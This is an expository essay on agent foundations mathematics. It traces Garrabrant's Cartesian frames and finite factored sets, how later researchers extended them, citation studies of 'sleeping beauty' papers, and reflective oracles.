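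He also proved that no agent can both control and observe the same fact, as long as its environment has at least one possible state. Suppose an agent controls whether a lamp ends up lit. It has one row in which the lamp is always lit and another in which it is always dark. To observe the lamp as well, the agent would need a row that matches the dark row whenever the lamp is lit and the lit row whenever the lamp is dark, and no such row can exist. Garrabrant thought this hinted at time, since the facts an agent can observe seem to come before the facts it controls.

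Oddly, the agent loses all control if we add a third column for a meteor that destroys the Earth before the agent is born, with the same world in every row. Any fact the agent can ensure must be true in the meteor world, and any fact it can prevent must be false there, so it can't do both for the same fact. It can still ensure that, if no meteor comes, it has an umbrella. Garrabrant defined an operation called "assume" that removes the meteor column and restores the agent's control.

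### Agents within agents

Much of the theory is about subagents, which are agents that form part of other agents. Suppose Alice decides whether to bring an umbrella and Bob decides whether to bring a coat. As a team, they have four options, and their environment is the weather (rain or no rain). In Alice's frame, she has two options and Bob is part of her environment. Both frames contain the same eight worlds. Garrabrant called an agent like Alice a multiplicative subagent of the team. An additive subagent is more like the same agent after a commitment. If Alice promises never to carry an umbrella, she becomes an additive subagent of her earlier self, who had more options.

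One definition covers both kinds. Let the smaller agent have the frame $(A, E, \cdot)$ and the larger one $(B, F, \star)$. The first is a subagent of the second if, for every $e$ in $E$, there are functions $g : A \to B$ and $h : F \to E$ such that

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f \quad \text{for all } a \in A,\ f \in F$$

and $h$ takes the value $e$ at least once. In other words, whatever situation the smaller agent faces, its choice is also a choice by the larger agent. Take the situation in which Bob brings a coat and it rains. Here $g$ turns Alice's "umbrella" into the team's "umbrella and coat", and $h$ turns the team's "rain" into Alice's "Bob has a coat and it rains".

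Mathematicians had studied Cartesian frames for decades under the name Chu spaces. Garrabrant acknowledged this in his first post and said he had chosen a new name because he interpreted them as agents and environments, which led him to different mathematical questions. Anyone who knows Chu spaces can therefore check and extend the mathematics without him. Ramana Kumar mentioned during the talk recorded in *Finite Factored Sets* that he had formalised frames in HOL, a proof checker. But the research depended on Garrabrant to judge which constructions describe something true about agents.

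### Why Garrabrant moved on

Garrabrant asked for collaborators in his first post on Cartesian frames, and said he would be pleased if a decent-sized group came to use frames as readily as the standard picture of an agent exchanging signals with its environment. He gave talks and held office hours on four Sundays. But by the end of 2020 he was already asking himself what the theory lacked. Someone who answered his request in October would have had perhaps two months to learn the new algebra before he began to turn away from it.

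Garrabrant explained his dissatisfaction to Filan. Using the table means assuming that each choice and environment together lead to exactly one world, and that the two can vary independently, so that it makes sense to change the weather and leave the umbrella alone. Garrabrant had set out to derive ideas such as time from something simpler, but by the end he felt that the function from $A \times E$ to $W$ was "itself derived, but not treated that way".

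Garrabrant could already describe the function in a Cartesian frame as a relation with an extra condition, that every input has exactly one output. He wanted a similar account of what makes $A$ and $E$ independent of each other. His search for the right conditions led him to a notion of independence he called orthogonality, and from there to factored sets, which he defines as sets expressed as Cartesian products.

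The treatment of time was also a disappointment. The last of the twelve posts defines temporal relations within a frame, but in the closing pages of the finite factored sets paper, Garrabrant judged that frames mostly fail to capture time and that factored sets succeed. As with logical induction, he thought the theory rested on something he hadn't yet explained, though he had found no error in the theorems.

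### What other people did with frames

The first response from another researcher came quickly, in February 2021, when Stuart Armstrong compared frames with his own "generalised models", which assign probabilities to combinations of features. He turned a frame into a generalised model by listing every combination of an option, an environment and a world, and giving a probability of zero to those that contradict the table. The first umbrella table gives $2 \times 2 \times 4 = 16$ combinations, of which four have a positive probability. He proved that every frame corresponds to at least one generalised model of this kind, and that the maps between frames carry over too. This showed how the two formalisms relate, but didn't take Garrabrant's questions about control and observation further.

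In the philosophers' version, which followed in September 2021, Garrabrant and colleagues concentrate on two uses for the theory. One is to describe the same decision at different levels of detail. One set of worlds might specify only that Amy has a sandwich for lunch, while a finer set might also specify the colour of her socks. A function from the finer set to the coarser one turns any frame over the finer set into a frame over the coarser one.

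The other use is to compare the rationality of groups with that of their members. Some earlier work counted a group as rational if all its members succeeded, which left the group with no actions of its own. With frames, a philosopher can treat the group as an agent whose options differ from those of any member, and judge it by the same standard as an individual. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild also ask which members' values most need to stay aligned with the group's. They offer the theory as a set of tools for such questions, but no later philosophical paper appears to have used it to answer one.

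Cartesian frames did influence how some people thought. Ben Pace, reviewing the best LessWrong posts of 2020, gave the first post on frames his highest recommendation because the question "what facts about the world can I force to be true?" had changed his view of his own life. He missed the idea the first few times he read the mathematics and understood it only after seeing examples. His review is good evidence that the theory is worth teaching, though an idea can spread this way without anyone proving anything new about it.

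Only one later paper seems to build directly on the mathematics of Cartesian frames. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) treats a language model as a simulator that can play many characters, so it needs a framework with many agents. Garrabrant had handled several agents by combining frames. Marks gives each agent its own dimension and calls the result a Cartesian object. With two options each for Alice, Bob and the weather, the object is a cube of eight worlds.

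Marks also brings in probability, for example by defining the facts an agent can bring about with at least a given certainty if the others behave in particular ways. But when discussing language models, Marks drops the distinction between agent and environment, which is the whole point of a frame, because Marks considers it unimportant there and a complication to the notation. The paper's main safety argument, that one simulated character can't prove that another is aligned by inspecting its design, relies more on a known obstacle from mathematical logic than on anything specific to frames.

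Cartesian frames might partly meet a need that other researchers have since identified. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something counts as an agent depends on the observer's frame of reference. If a person is holding a stick, one can draw the agent's boundary to include the stick or leave it out, and this choice may change important properties of the agent. The paper calls a precise mathematical construction of these reference frames a natural next step. A Cartesian frame already describes one division between agent and environment exactly, and the theory relates different divisions of the same worlds. But a reference frame in the paper's sense also involves a choice of causal variables, which a Cartesian frame does not include.

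### Garrabrant's second thoughts

*«Boundaries», Part 1*, by Garrabrant's former co-author Critch (2022), began a series of posts on what separates a living thing or a social group from its surroundings. Garrabrant returned to frames in autumn 2022 with a reply, *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), which distinguishes two ways of picking out an agent. The first is to draw a boundary around the objects that make it up, such as the atoms in an animal. The second, which he called a frame, is to split the possible states of the world into the agent's states and the environment's states. He preferred frames because they also work for a gene, an algorithm or an idea that spreads from person to person, where nobody can list the atoms.

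He then allowed the two sides to overlap. Imagine two gardens that share a fence. The fence has two possible states, and each state leaves three possibilities for the rest of the first garden and four for the rest of the second. Counting the fence as part of both, the first garden has six states and the second has eight, which makes 48 pairs. In half of them the gardens disagree about the fence, so only 24 are possible. Once the state of the fence is fixed, the gardens vary independently. In symbols, the set of possible states is

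$$S = \sum_{f \in B} (A|f) \times (E|f)$$

where $B$ is the set of states of the shared boundary, and $A|f$ and $E|f$ are the states of the inside and the outside that agree with $f$.

This new, informal definition of "frame" was narrower than the one from 2020. It gives each world one state of the agent and one of the environment, whereas in the original theory several pairs could lead to the same world, as they do in the meteor column.

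The post also weakened the case for the replacement, finite factored sets. Garrabrant wrote that they had largely been about finding the one true underlying way to factor the world, and that he no longer expected things to be so simple. He thought researchers might need several frames at once, with no single factorisation beneath them all. When he published the post, he added that factored sets were wrong in one respect, because they could not express the direction in which one thing depends on another.

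Garrabrant didn't return to working on Cartesian frames. When Critch suggested renaming them "Cartesian factorizations", Garrabrant answered that the benefit seemed small and that he cared more about building up factored sets.

### The unfinished translation

Garrabrant had hoped to carry the theory of frames over to factored sets, and he made a real start. In the closing pages of the finite factored sets paper, he notes that a factored set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame that no longer records which factor is the agent. Alice, Bob and the weather each become a factor, and the team of Alice and Bob is a pair of factors.

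The concept of observation carries over rather well from Cartesian frames. Under the new definition, an agent observes a fact if its choice can't affect whether the fact holds and, when the fact doesn't hold, its choice makes no difference to anything it cares about. To observe both sides of a question, an agent must divide into subagents that each observe one side.

The person at the window can be split in this way into one subagent that decides what to do if it rains and another that decides what to do if it's sunny. Each has two options, and the weather has two states, so the factored set has eight elements, one for each cell of the four-row table. Neither subagent's choice has any effect in the other's weather, so the definition gives the same answer as the frame did.

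Subagents caused more trouble. In the interview Garrabrant proposed that a member $C$ is a subagent of a team $D$ if, once the team's output is known, learning more about the member's choice gives no further information about the world $W$. He called this "screening off", and in the notation of factored sets it reads

$$C \perp W \mid D$$

Suppose a committee decides by majority vote whether to build a bridge. If its members affect the outside world only through the result, the result screens off each member's vote from the outside world.

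The formula has the drawback of being symmetric. If $D$ screens off $C$ from $W$, it also screens off $W$ from $C$, so by the same definition the world is a subagent of the committee. The definition for frames didn't have this problem. Garrabrant said the translation might have lost something. Filan asked whether restricting what counts as an agent would break the symmetry. Garrabrant agreed that it could, but saw no good reason to add a restriction, since he was trying to avoid deciding what counts as an agent.

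This answer makes sense for a theory of time or information, but it gives up a good deal for a theory of agency. Garrabrant admitted that he felt more confused about how to define an agent with factored sets than he had before. He had usually defined agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past because the agent predicts it. Factored sets were meant to resolve such loops, and so removed the feature he had used to recognise agents. He had a vague hope of defining agents as things whose internal order of events differs from the physical order.

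Commitments are another gap. In his closing pages, he explains how to translate a multiplicative subagent, such as Alice as a member of her team, but gives no matching construction for an additive subagent, such as Alice after she makes a promise. In 2020 he had given a single definition that covered both kinds.

Nobody appears to have published a complete translation since. The successor's own literature would have been the most natural place for one, but Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) develop the successor as a theory of causality in *Factored Space Models*. They want to describe, for example, both the energy of every particle in a gas and the temperature those energies determine. Their definitions and main theorem are about variables.

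### Is "superseded" the right word?

Judged by Garrabrant's intentions, factored sets have superseded Cartesian frames. He meant them to capture many of the frames' benefits and has said that he would rather build on the newer theory. The results on time and levels of description also support calling the frames superseded. But for subagents, factored sets offer only a definition with a known flaw and a partial construction. A researcher who wants to study how agents combine will find more in the 2020 posts on Cartesian frames than in anything published about factored sets.

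The other labels are no better. Marks's definitions from January 2024 count as new results, so under the three-year rule frames are continued rather than dormant until the end of January 2027. That label is generous for a theory kept going by one paper that drops its central distinction halfway through, and it shows how much the rule can depend on a single author.

Cartesian frames have been superseded, and their theory of agency remains unfinished. Finishing it would require deciding whether the symmetry between a subagent and the world is a harmless side effect or a sign that the definition is wrong. An expert on Chu spaces could prove theorems about either version, but couldn't settle that question from the mathematics alone. Garrabrant is the only person known to have worked on this question so far.

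## Finite factored sets and the people who continued them

A finite factored set is a finite set of possibilities together with a list of separate questions whose answers identify each possibility exactly. Garrabrant presented the theory in a May 2021 talk, transcribed as *Finite Factored Sets*, and said he was about as excited by it as by logical induction. Other people have probably extended it more than either of his earlier frameworks. They have settled several problems he left open, including one that a student solved in a bachelor's thesis. But Garrabrant wanted the theory mainly for studying embedded agents, and hardly anyone else has published on that use.

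### Factors and histories

If we toss two coins and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the possible results form the set $S = \{00, 01, 10, 11\}$. The question "what did the first coin show?" splits this set into two parts, $\{00, 01\}$ and $\{10, 11\}$. Such a split is a partition, and Garrabrant treats every partition as a variable.

A factorisation of $S$ is a set of partitions, called factors, each with at least two parts. If you choose one part from every factor, exactly one element of $S$ must lie in all the parts you chose. The questions "what did the first coin show?" and "what did the second coin show?" give a factorisation because each pair of answers matches exactly one result. For example, "heads" and "tails" match only 10. If you replace the second question with "how many heads were there?", they no longer do, because no result has tails on the first coin and two heads in total.

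Three questions split $S$ into equal halves: what the first coin showed, what the second showed, and whether they differ. Any two of these questions form a factorisation, and so does the single question "what was the whole result?", so $S$ has four factorisations. A set of six elements has 61, and a set of eight has 1,681. Garrabrant was surprised that this sequence was missing from an online encyclopedia of more than 300,000 sequences, which suggested to him that nobody had really studied the idea before.

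The two coins are the factors, $X$ and $Y$. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that is always enough to work out its value. The history of $X$ is $\{X\}$. Let $Z$ be the XOR ("exclusive or") of the coins, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Working out $Z$ requires both coins, so its history is $\{X, Y\}$.

Garrabrant defines both time and separateness from histories. Writing $h(A)$ for the history of $A$:

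- $A$ is before $B$ if $h(A) \subset h(B)$, meaning that $B$'s history contains all of $A$'s and something more.
- $A$ is orthogonal to $B$, written $A \perp B$, if $h(A) \cap h(B) = \varnothing$, meaning that they have no factor in common.

The first coin is therefore before the XOR and orthogonal to the second coin, but not orthogonal to the XOR.

Garrabrant's example from the Game of Life helps explain why he calls the subset relation "before". In this game, squares on a grid turn on or off at each step depending on their neighbours. The factors are the squares of the starting grid. A square's state after one step depends on nine of them, and its state after two steps depends on 25, including those nine. So its state after one step comes before its state after two, even though the definition of "before" doesn't involve steps.

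### Orthogonality and independence

Two variables are statistically independent if knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. The XOR and the first coin can be independent without being orthogonal. If the second coin is fair, it has a 50% chance of differing from the first whether the first shows 0 or 1, so seeing the first coin doesn't help you guess the XOR.

Now suppose the second coin shows 1 in 90% of tosses. The XOR is then 1 with probability 90% if the first coin shows 0, and 10% if it shows 1. The XOR was independent of the first coin only by coincidence, because the second coin was exactly fair.

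The main theorem of the theory, which Garrabrant calls the fundamental theorem, excludes such coincidences by considering many distributions at once. A distribution $P$ factorises if its factors are independent of one another:

$$P(s) = \prod_{b \in B} P([s]_b)$$

Here $B$ is the set of factors and $[s]_b$ is the part of factor $b$ that contains $s$. According to the theorem, two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every distribution that factorises. One biased coin is enough to show that the XOR and the first coin are not orthogonal.

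The theorem also covers independence given a third variable. Conditioning on a third variable can make independent variables dependent. If you know that the coins differ, seeing the first tells you the second, so $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal but not orthogonal given $Z$. Conditional orthogonality needs a definition of history with an extra condition. Garrabrant told his audience that he wouldn't try to give an intuition for this condition and would justify it by its consequences instead. His proof of the theorem turns events into polynomials and takes about eight pages.

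### The comparison with causal graphs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents causes with graphs, using dots for variables and arrows for direct influences. His methods can sometimes determine the direction of an arrow from observations alone. Garrabrant called this the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein. But he objected that somebody first has to choose the variables, and that this choice largely determines the conclusions.

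Wache (2022), in *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, illustrates the difference with two bits that have these probabilities.

| Result | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 1% | 9% | 81% | 9% |

The bits are related, since the second is 0 in 10% of cases when the first is 0 and in 90% of cases when the first is 1. With only these two variables, Pearl's method can't determine whether the first bit influences the second, the second influences the first, or something else influences both.

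Garrabrant also considers $Z$, the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 in 90% of cases whatever the first bit $X$ is. $X$ and $Z$ are independent, so he assumes that they are orthogonal. It follows that $X$ is before the second bit $Y$.

1. $X$ and $Z$ have no factor in common.
2. Anyone who knows $Y$ and $Z$ can work out $X$, so every factor in $X$'s history belongs to the history of $Y$ or $Z$. None of them belongs to $Z$'s, so they all belong to $Y$'s.
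3. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ had the same history. Anyone who knows $X$ and $Y$ can work out $Z$, so $Z$'s history would lie inside $X$'s. But they have no factor in common, so $Z$'s history would be empty and $Z$ would never vary. It does vary, so the histories are different.
4. $Y$'s history therefore contains all of $X$'s and something more.

This holds for every factored set that fits the data, including those with hidden factors. The data could arise, for example, if someone sends the bit $X$ down a faulty line that flips it 90% of the time, and $Y$ is the bit that arrives.

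Wache also shows that Pearl's method gives the same answer if someone adds the XOR as a third variable, so the two methods agree about the evidence. The advantage of Garrabrant's method is that nobody needs to think of the XOR first.

The example also shows that "before" has an unusual meaning here. As Mayer pointed out, the first bit and the XOR are interchangeable, so the XOR is before the second bit too. In the faulty line, whether the bit gets flipped therefore comes before the bit that arrives. More generally, earlier variables are the more basic ones. Garrabrant hoped this could distinguish natural concepts, such as "blue", from contrived combinations of colour and number. He suggested to Filan that individual neurons in a neural network might be similarly contrived combinations, and that people might misunderstand a network by treating each neuron as a separate thing.

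However, considering every variable takes a lot of computation. Two bits have four possible results and 15 partitions, three bits have 4,140 partitions, and four bits have more than 10 billion.

### Extending the theory to infinite sets

Garrabrant ended his online series on 31 August 2021 with a post on applications and future work in inference, infinity and embedded agency. He had already told Filan about several other projects, so his open problems were unusually well documented.

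The infinite case attracted people first. It is hard because both the theorem and the definition of history can fail. One example is an endless series of coin tosses, with each toss as a factor, and the questions "is every toss heads?" and "is every toss tails?" If there is any chance that every toss is heads, later tosses must be almost certain to land heads, so there is no chance that every toss is tails. At least one of these outcomes therefore has probability zero in any distribution that factorises, which makes the questions independent. But both questions depend on every toss, so it would be strange to call them orthogonal.

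Whether an infinite sequence of coin tosses contains finitely many heads is a problem for histories, because there is no smallest set of tosses that answers the question. You could skip the first million tosses, or any other finite number, and still find the answer from the rest, so no individual toss is necessary.

Diffractor, the co-developer of infra-Bayesianism, published a solution nine days after Garrabrant's post. *Countably Factored Spaces* (2021) keeps the definitions but restricts the allowed questions. In the coin example, a yes-or-no question is allowed only if some fixed, finite number of tosses always settles it, which rules out all three awkward questions. Histories then work as before, even with infinitely many factors. Diffractor proved that orthogonal variables are independent but couldn't prove the converse, and invited readers to try.

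Diffractor also reported that Filan, working separately, had extended all the results to countable sets, whose elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Filan allowed only finitely many factors, but he proved the whole theorem, with essential help from another researcher. His result confirms, for countable sets, Garrabrant's conjecture that the theorem holds for any set with finitely many factors.

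Filan's version doesn't cover quantities that can take a continuous range of values, such as temperature, which scientists often measure. Diffractor's version does, but it includes only half of the theorem.

### Mayer's thesis

In July 2023 Matthias Mayer summarised his bachelor's thesis in *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*. Mayer starts with the factors and multiplies them to get the set, whereas Garrabrant had started with the set and looked for ways to split it into factors. Mayer also replaces partitions with functions, so that the XOR becomes an ordinary function of two bits. The two presentations are mathematically equivalent, but Mayer thought his was more natural.

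He also proved that inference is decidable, which was one of the problems in Garrabrant's post. The question was whether a program could always determine, from a list of which variables are orthogonal, whether one variable must come before another. A program can search for a factored set that fits the list but puts the variables in a different order. If it finds one, the answer is no. But there are infinitely many factored sets to search, since one can always add another hidden factor, so this search might run forever without showing that the answer is yes.

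Garrabrant had realised that only finitely many of these factored sets differ in any way that matters, so there must be some size beyond which a program can stop searching. He didn't know whether a program could calculate that size. Mayer's proof shows that some program can always reach an answer, although it might take far too long to be useful.

Mayer also showed how to turn any of Pearl's graphs into a factored set, and how to represent an intervention, in which someone sets a variable from outside the system. Chris van Merwijk had asked on LessWrong in March 2022 how to represent interventions with factored sets. Mayer's definition of an intervention gives the same probabilities as Pearl's.

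Mayer also found another definition of conditional history, the part of the theory for which Garrabrant had offered no intuition. The new definition makes some proofs shorter and clearer. This is a small counterexample to the idea that only the architect can explain a definition, though Naur might have replied that Mayer had built his own theory of the subject, which need not be the same as Garrabrant's.

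Mayer told David Reber that he planned to work on efficient inference next. Reber had asked whether factored sets could help a computer discover the objects in a video or the concepts inside a language model. Either use would need a fast method, and nobody appears to have published one.

### The papers of December 2024

Mayer was also working on the infinite case. In October 2023 he posted a counterexample and, three days later, a definition of history that avoids the earlier difficulties. A version of the fundamental theorem followed in November. By the end of 2024 he had written a general account, *A Theory of Structural Independence*, as a paper in probability theory.

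In this version, a variable's history can depend on chance. Suppose a switch determines whether a screen shows the number on a red die or a blue one. The screen's history is the red die if you know the switch is set to red, and the blue die if you know it is set to blue. Mayer proved that the histories of two variables given a third share no factors exactly when the independence of the factors guarantees that the two variables are independent given the third. The histories may still overlap in cases that have probability zero.

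Two days later Mayer submitted the factored space models paper, whose co-authors include Garrabrant and Wache. It presents the theory to causality researchers and begins by describing a weakness of causal graphs.

A good graph should satisfy two conditions. The Markov condition requires that variables separated in the graph be independent in the data, and faithfulness requires the converse. When some variables determine others exactly, generally no graph satisfies both.

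We can see why with the gas from the previous section. Let $E$ be the complete list of its particles' energies, $T$ the temperature those energies determine, and $G$ the reading on a slightly unreliable thermometer.

- If you know $E$, you already know $T$, so $T$ can't tell you anything more about $G$. A faithful graph therefore has no arrow between $T$ and $G$.
- If you know $T$, the individual energies can't tell you anything more about $G$. A faithful graph therefore has no arrow between $E$ and $G$.

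The thermometer is left with no arrows, so the Markov condition implies that its reading is independent of the temperature, which is absurd for a thermometer.

A factored set has no such difficulty. Its factors could be the thermometer's random error and the starting conditions that fix the particles' energies. The history of $T$ then contains only the starting conditions, while the history of $G$ also contains the error, so the temperature comes before the reading. The 2024 paper proves that its version of orthogonality, structural independence, is equivalent to statistical independence in every distribution that factorises. An older theorem about Pearl's graphs is a special case of this result.

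### What happened to the 2021 list

The table compares Garrabrant's suggestions with what other people are known to have done.

| Suggestion | Who took it up | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one variable must come before another | Mayer | 2023 | Proof that a program can always do this |
| Do so efficiently | Mayer planned to | 2023 | No published method |
| Infinite sets | Diffractor, Filan and Mayer | 2021 to 2024 | Two partial extensions, then a general theorem |
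| Category theory | Nobody directly | | Mayer's use of functions is a step towards it |
| Symmetric factored sets | Nobody | | |
| Physics and continuous time | Nobody | | The infinite versions remove one obstacle |
| Embedded agency | Garrabrant | 2022 | New definitions for counterfactuals |

Most of the successes came on problems that Garrabrant had stated exactly. If someone proves that inference is decidable, everyone can tell that the problem is solved. His suggestion about physics was much vaguer, and a physicist would first have to find the right question to ask. Garrabrant observed that his notion of "before", unlike a graph of arrows, doesn't depend on a chain of separate steps, and he hoped that it could therefore describe continuous time.

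Category theory is an odder omission, because Garrabrant had already worked out much of the translation. He abandoned it because he kept changing his mind about the definitions and wasn't finishing anything. He told Filan he could talk to anyone very interested in completing it.

Symmetric factored sets were meant to handle fair coins. Suppose you observe many tosses of two coins, and the second is fair. The first coin appears independent of both the second coin and the XOR of the two. If you treat both facts as orthogonality, the earlier argument places the first coin's history inside the second's, but the two histories are also disjoint. The first coin's history must then be empty, which would mean the coin always lands the same way, so no factored set fits these observations.

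Real coins are never exactly fair, but an agent may give several possibilities equal probabilities because it has no reason to prefer any of them. Garrabrant expected logical inductors to do this often, at least approximately, which was one obstacle to using factored sets to find out which mathematical facts depend on which others. He suggested adding rules about which factors can be swapped. For example, a rule that any two of five coins can be swapped would require all five to have the same bias. He didn't know whether anything like the fundamental theorem would still be true with such rules.

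Of the extensions he described to Filan, he thought he was most likely to work on this one himself, because it might help with embedded agency. Nothing further about it seems to have appeared.

### How much help the successors had

The main contributors all had some connection to Garrabrant's community. Filan had interviewed Garrabrant at length before publishing two worked examples of conditional orthogonality. Diffractor already worked in agent foundations. Wache wrote her explanation after a workshop led by Wentworth, where participants practised making research easier to learn. Garrabrant gave her feedback, and two years later she was his co-author.

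Mayer is the closest thing to an independent successor. It isn't clear whether he consulted Garrabrant about his thesis, but he could have understood the problem he solved from a public post. By the end of 2024 he was also working with Garrabrant. The history of factored sets is therefore good evidence that other people can extend a framework while its architect is still willing to talk to them, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if he weren't.

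A few people with less obvious connections also wrote about the theory. Thomas Kehrenberg explored toy examples in 2022, and J Bostock wrote two posts in early 2024 on how to get from factored sets to graphs like Pearl's. Wache's post seems to have reached more readers than any of these. On LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* topic page, it has a higher score than Garrabrant's original talk.

Activity seems to have declined since then. The same page lists two posts from 2025, one of which is Mayer's link to his December 2024 paper, and none from 2026. A forum page is an incomplete record, since a statistician who used the theory would probably publish elsewhere. But if the December 2024 papers are the latest results, the framework counts as continued until December 2027 and as dormant after that unless somebody adds to it.

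### What became of embedded agency

In his 2021 talk, Garrabrant demonstrated inference from data because it was concrete, though he was more excited about using factored sets to model agents.

One problem Garrabrant had in mind is that decisions seem to involve loops. Suppose a baker bakes 40 loaves because she expects to sell them all. The sale seems to come before her decision, because expecting it led her to bake, but it also comes afterwards, because nobody can buy a loaf that doesn't exist yet. His answer is that the sale has two descriptions. Her forecast is a rough one ("all sold"), while a full description includes who bought each loaf and when. In a factored set, a rough description never has a larger history than a full one. The forecast can therefore come before the decision, and the detailed sale after it.

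Filan objected that a forecast can be wrong, in which case it doesn't describe what happened. Garrabrant accepted this but thought models with exact relationships would still be useful, just as people can usually treat two calculators as perfectly reliable copies of each other even though they never are.

His *Counterfactability*, posted in November 2022, deals with another problem about agents: when it makes sense to ask what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose both coins show heads and someone asks what would have happened if they had differed. Either coin could have been tails, so "would the first coin have shown tails?" has no definite answer. But if a player wins whenever the coins differ, "would the player have won?" does have one, because it doesn't matter which coin changes.

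Garrabrant had made this idea precise in 2021. A variable $X$ is counterfactable relative to $W$, the things we care about, if

$$H \perp W \mid X$$

where $H$ stands for the values of all the factors in $X$'s history. In other words, once you know $X$, knowing how it came about tells you nothing more about $W$. This is true if $X$ is the XOR and $W$ is whether the player wins, and false if $W$ is the first coin. An agent that compares its options has to ask such questions all the time, so the definition would help it to recognise which of them have clear answers.

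The later mathematicians still partly share Garrabrant's purpose. He told Filan that describing the same thing at different levels of detail was a major bottleneck for embedded agency, and the factored space models paper addresses that problem. But it covers variables in general, so a statistician can use the theorem without knowing about embedded agency.

The successors also worked from definitions that Garrabrant had come to doubt. In June 2021 he thought the basic theory was about right for his purposes and needed little adjustment. By autumn 2022 he thought it was wrong to leave out the direction in which one thing depends on another. Mayer's theorems gave the notion of independence a much firmer basis, but they don't obviously resolve the problem he saw. Anyone who wants to apply factored sets to agents still has to begin with Garrabrant's speculations from 2021 and *Counterfactability*,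 in which he warned that he would probably come to regret some of the definitions.

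## Whether dormant frameworks are revived

To count as revived, a framework must have a new result after at least three years without one. The clearest example in agent foundations is reflective oracles, a theory of how reasoners can predict one another. Its original authors published their main results in 2015 and 2016. New results appeared in August 2025, after a gap of almost nine years, and a Google group that included none of the original authors published more that November.

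It matters who does the reviving. Naur thought that nobody could rebuild the theory behind a dead program from documents alone, but an original author who comes back may not need to rebuild it. Revivals can therefore be graded by how much help the revivers had:

- An original author comes back and shares in the new work.
- Newcomers do the work, but an original author is available to help them.
- Newcomers use only what the original authors published.

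The less help they had, the better the evidence that a framework can outlast the people who built it.

### Papers that science ignored for years

Nobody seems to have measured how often researchers revive dormant theories. The closest evidence comes from research on "sleeping beauties", papers that attract little notice for years and then many citations. Anthony van Raan introduced the term in 2004 and summarised the earlier findings in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015). For papers that hardly anyone had cited, the chance of discovery fell as a power law with the length of neglect, so each doubling of the length divided the chance by the same factor. The length mattered less for papers that had gained a few more citations during that time.

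According to *Forsaking your own* (2025), Glänzel and colleagues examined about half a million papers from 1980 and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, objected that such conclusions depend on arbitrary thresholds for how long a paper must be ignored and how many citations it must then receive. They studied 22 million papers with a measure that has no thresholds. Let $c_t$ be the number of citations a paper receives in year $t$ after publication, and let $t_m$ be the year in which it receives the most. Their "beauty coefficient" is

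$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\frac{c_{t_m} - c_0}{t_m}\, t + c_0 - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}$$

The first two terms in the numerator describe a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to those in its most-cited year, and the sum measures how far its actual citations fall below that line. A paper whose yearly citations climb steadily from 0 to 20 over ten years scores 0. A paper with no citations until year 10, when it gets 20, scores 90. If the 20 citations arrive in year 20 instead, the score is 190.

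Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, and called the phenomenon "far from exceptional". This is compatible with the findings about 1980, because even if only one paper in a thousand were a sleeping beauty, there would be 22,000 among 22 million.

### Why a citation is weaker than a revival

Van Raan's most extreme example of a sleeping beauty was a physics paper from the 1980s that was first cited about ten years after publication. *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019) traces what happened to it after 2004. Physicists still cited it, but so did people in management science, biological engineering and marketing, who used it as an example of a sleeping beauty. We can't tell from those citations whether anyone had developed the physics.

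Something similar happened to Eugene Garfield's 1980 paper, an early work on delayed recognition. *Forsaking your own* reports that the paper was itself a sleeping beauty that woke after 26 years. Of the 187 citations it received after van Raan's 2004 paper, 141 came from works that also cited van Raan, so most of the people who cited Garfield in that period may have found his paper through van Raan's.

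A neglected paper can also start gathering citations by chance. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulates scientists who cite papers at random, and the simulation produces both ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, which are papers that go largely unnoticed for years and then become widely cited. The simulated papers have no content, so their revival doesn't depend on anyone rediscovering their ideas.

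Conversely, a theory can be cited regularly without producing new results. Reflective oracles were well known in agent foundations even when work on them had apparently stopped. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant described them as "a very general solution" to a problem about agents that model each other, but added that models of rational agents based on reflective oracles still had several major limitations. Studies of sleeping beauties would probably not count the 2015 paper, despite the apparent lack of new work on the theory.

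### The problem of predicting a predictor

Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction, treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter programs. It can learn any pattern that a program could produce. But no program can carry out the method exactly, so its possible explanations leave out any world that contains someone using it. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, called this "a pretty fundamental flaw", because the real world may well contain other reasoners as powerful as the one making the predictions.

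The obvious repair is to add an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, but this doesn't remove the problem. An oracle that covers every ordinary program would let the ideal predictor work out its forecasts, but the predictor would then be a program with an oracle, which the oracle doesn't cover. A stronger oracle could cover that predictor, but not a predictor that uses the stronger oracle. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that this happens with every oracle whose answers are fixed.

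Fallenstein and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither program ever finishes. Their predictions also could not both be right. If the first player were certain to choose heads, the second would choose tails, and the first would predict this and choose tails instead.

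### How a reflective oracle answers

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can use the same oracle. Each question names a program $M$ and a probability $p$, and asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. For programs that always finish and output 0 or 1, the rule is

$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the oracle answers 1}$$
$$P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the oracle answers 0}$$

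If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The hardest test is a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Let $M$ ask the oracle whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then output 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $r$, then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1 - r$.

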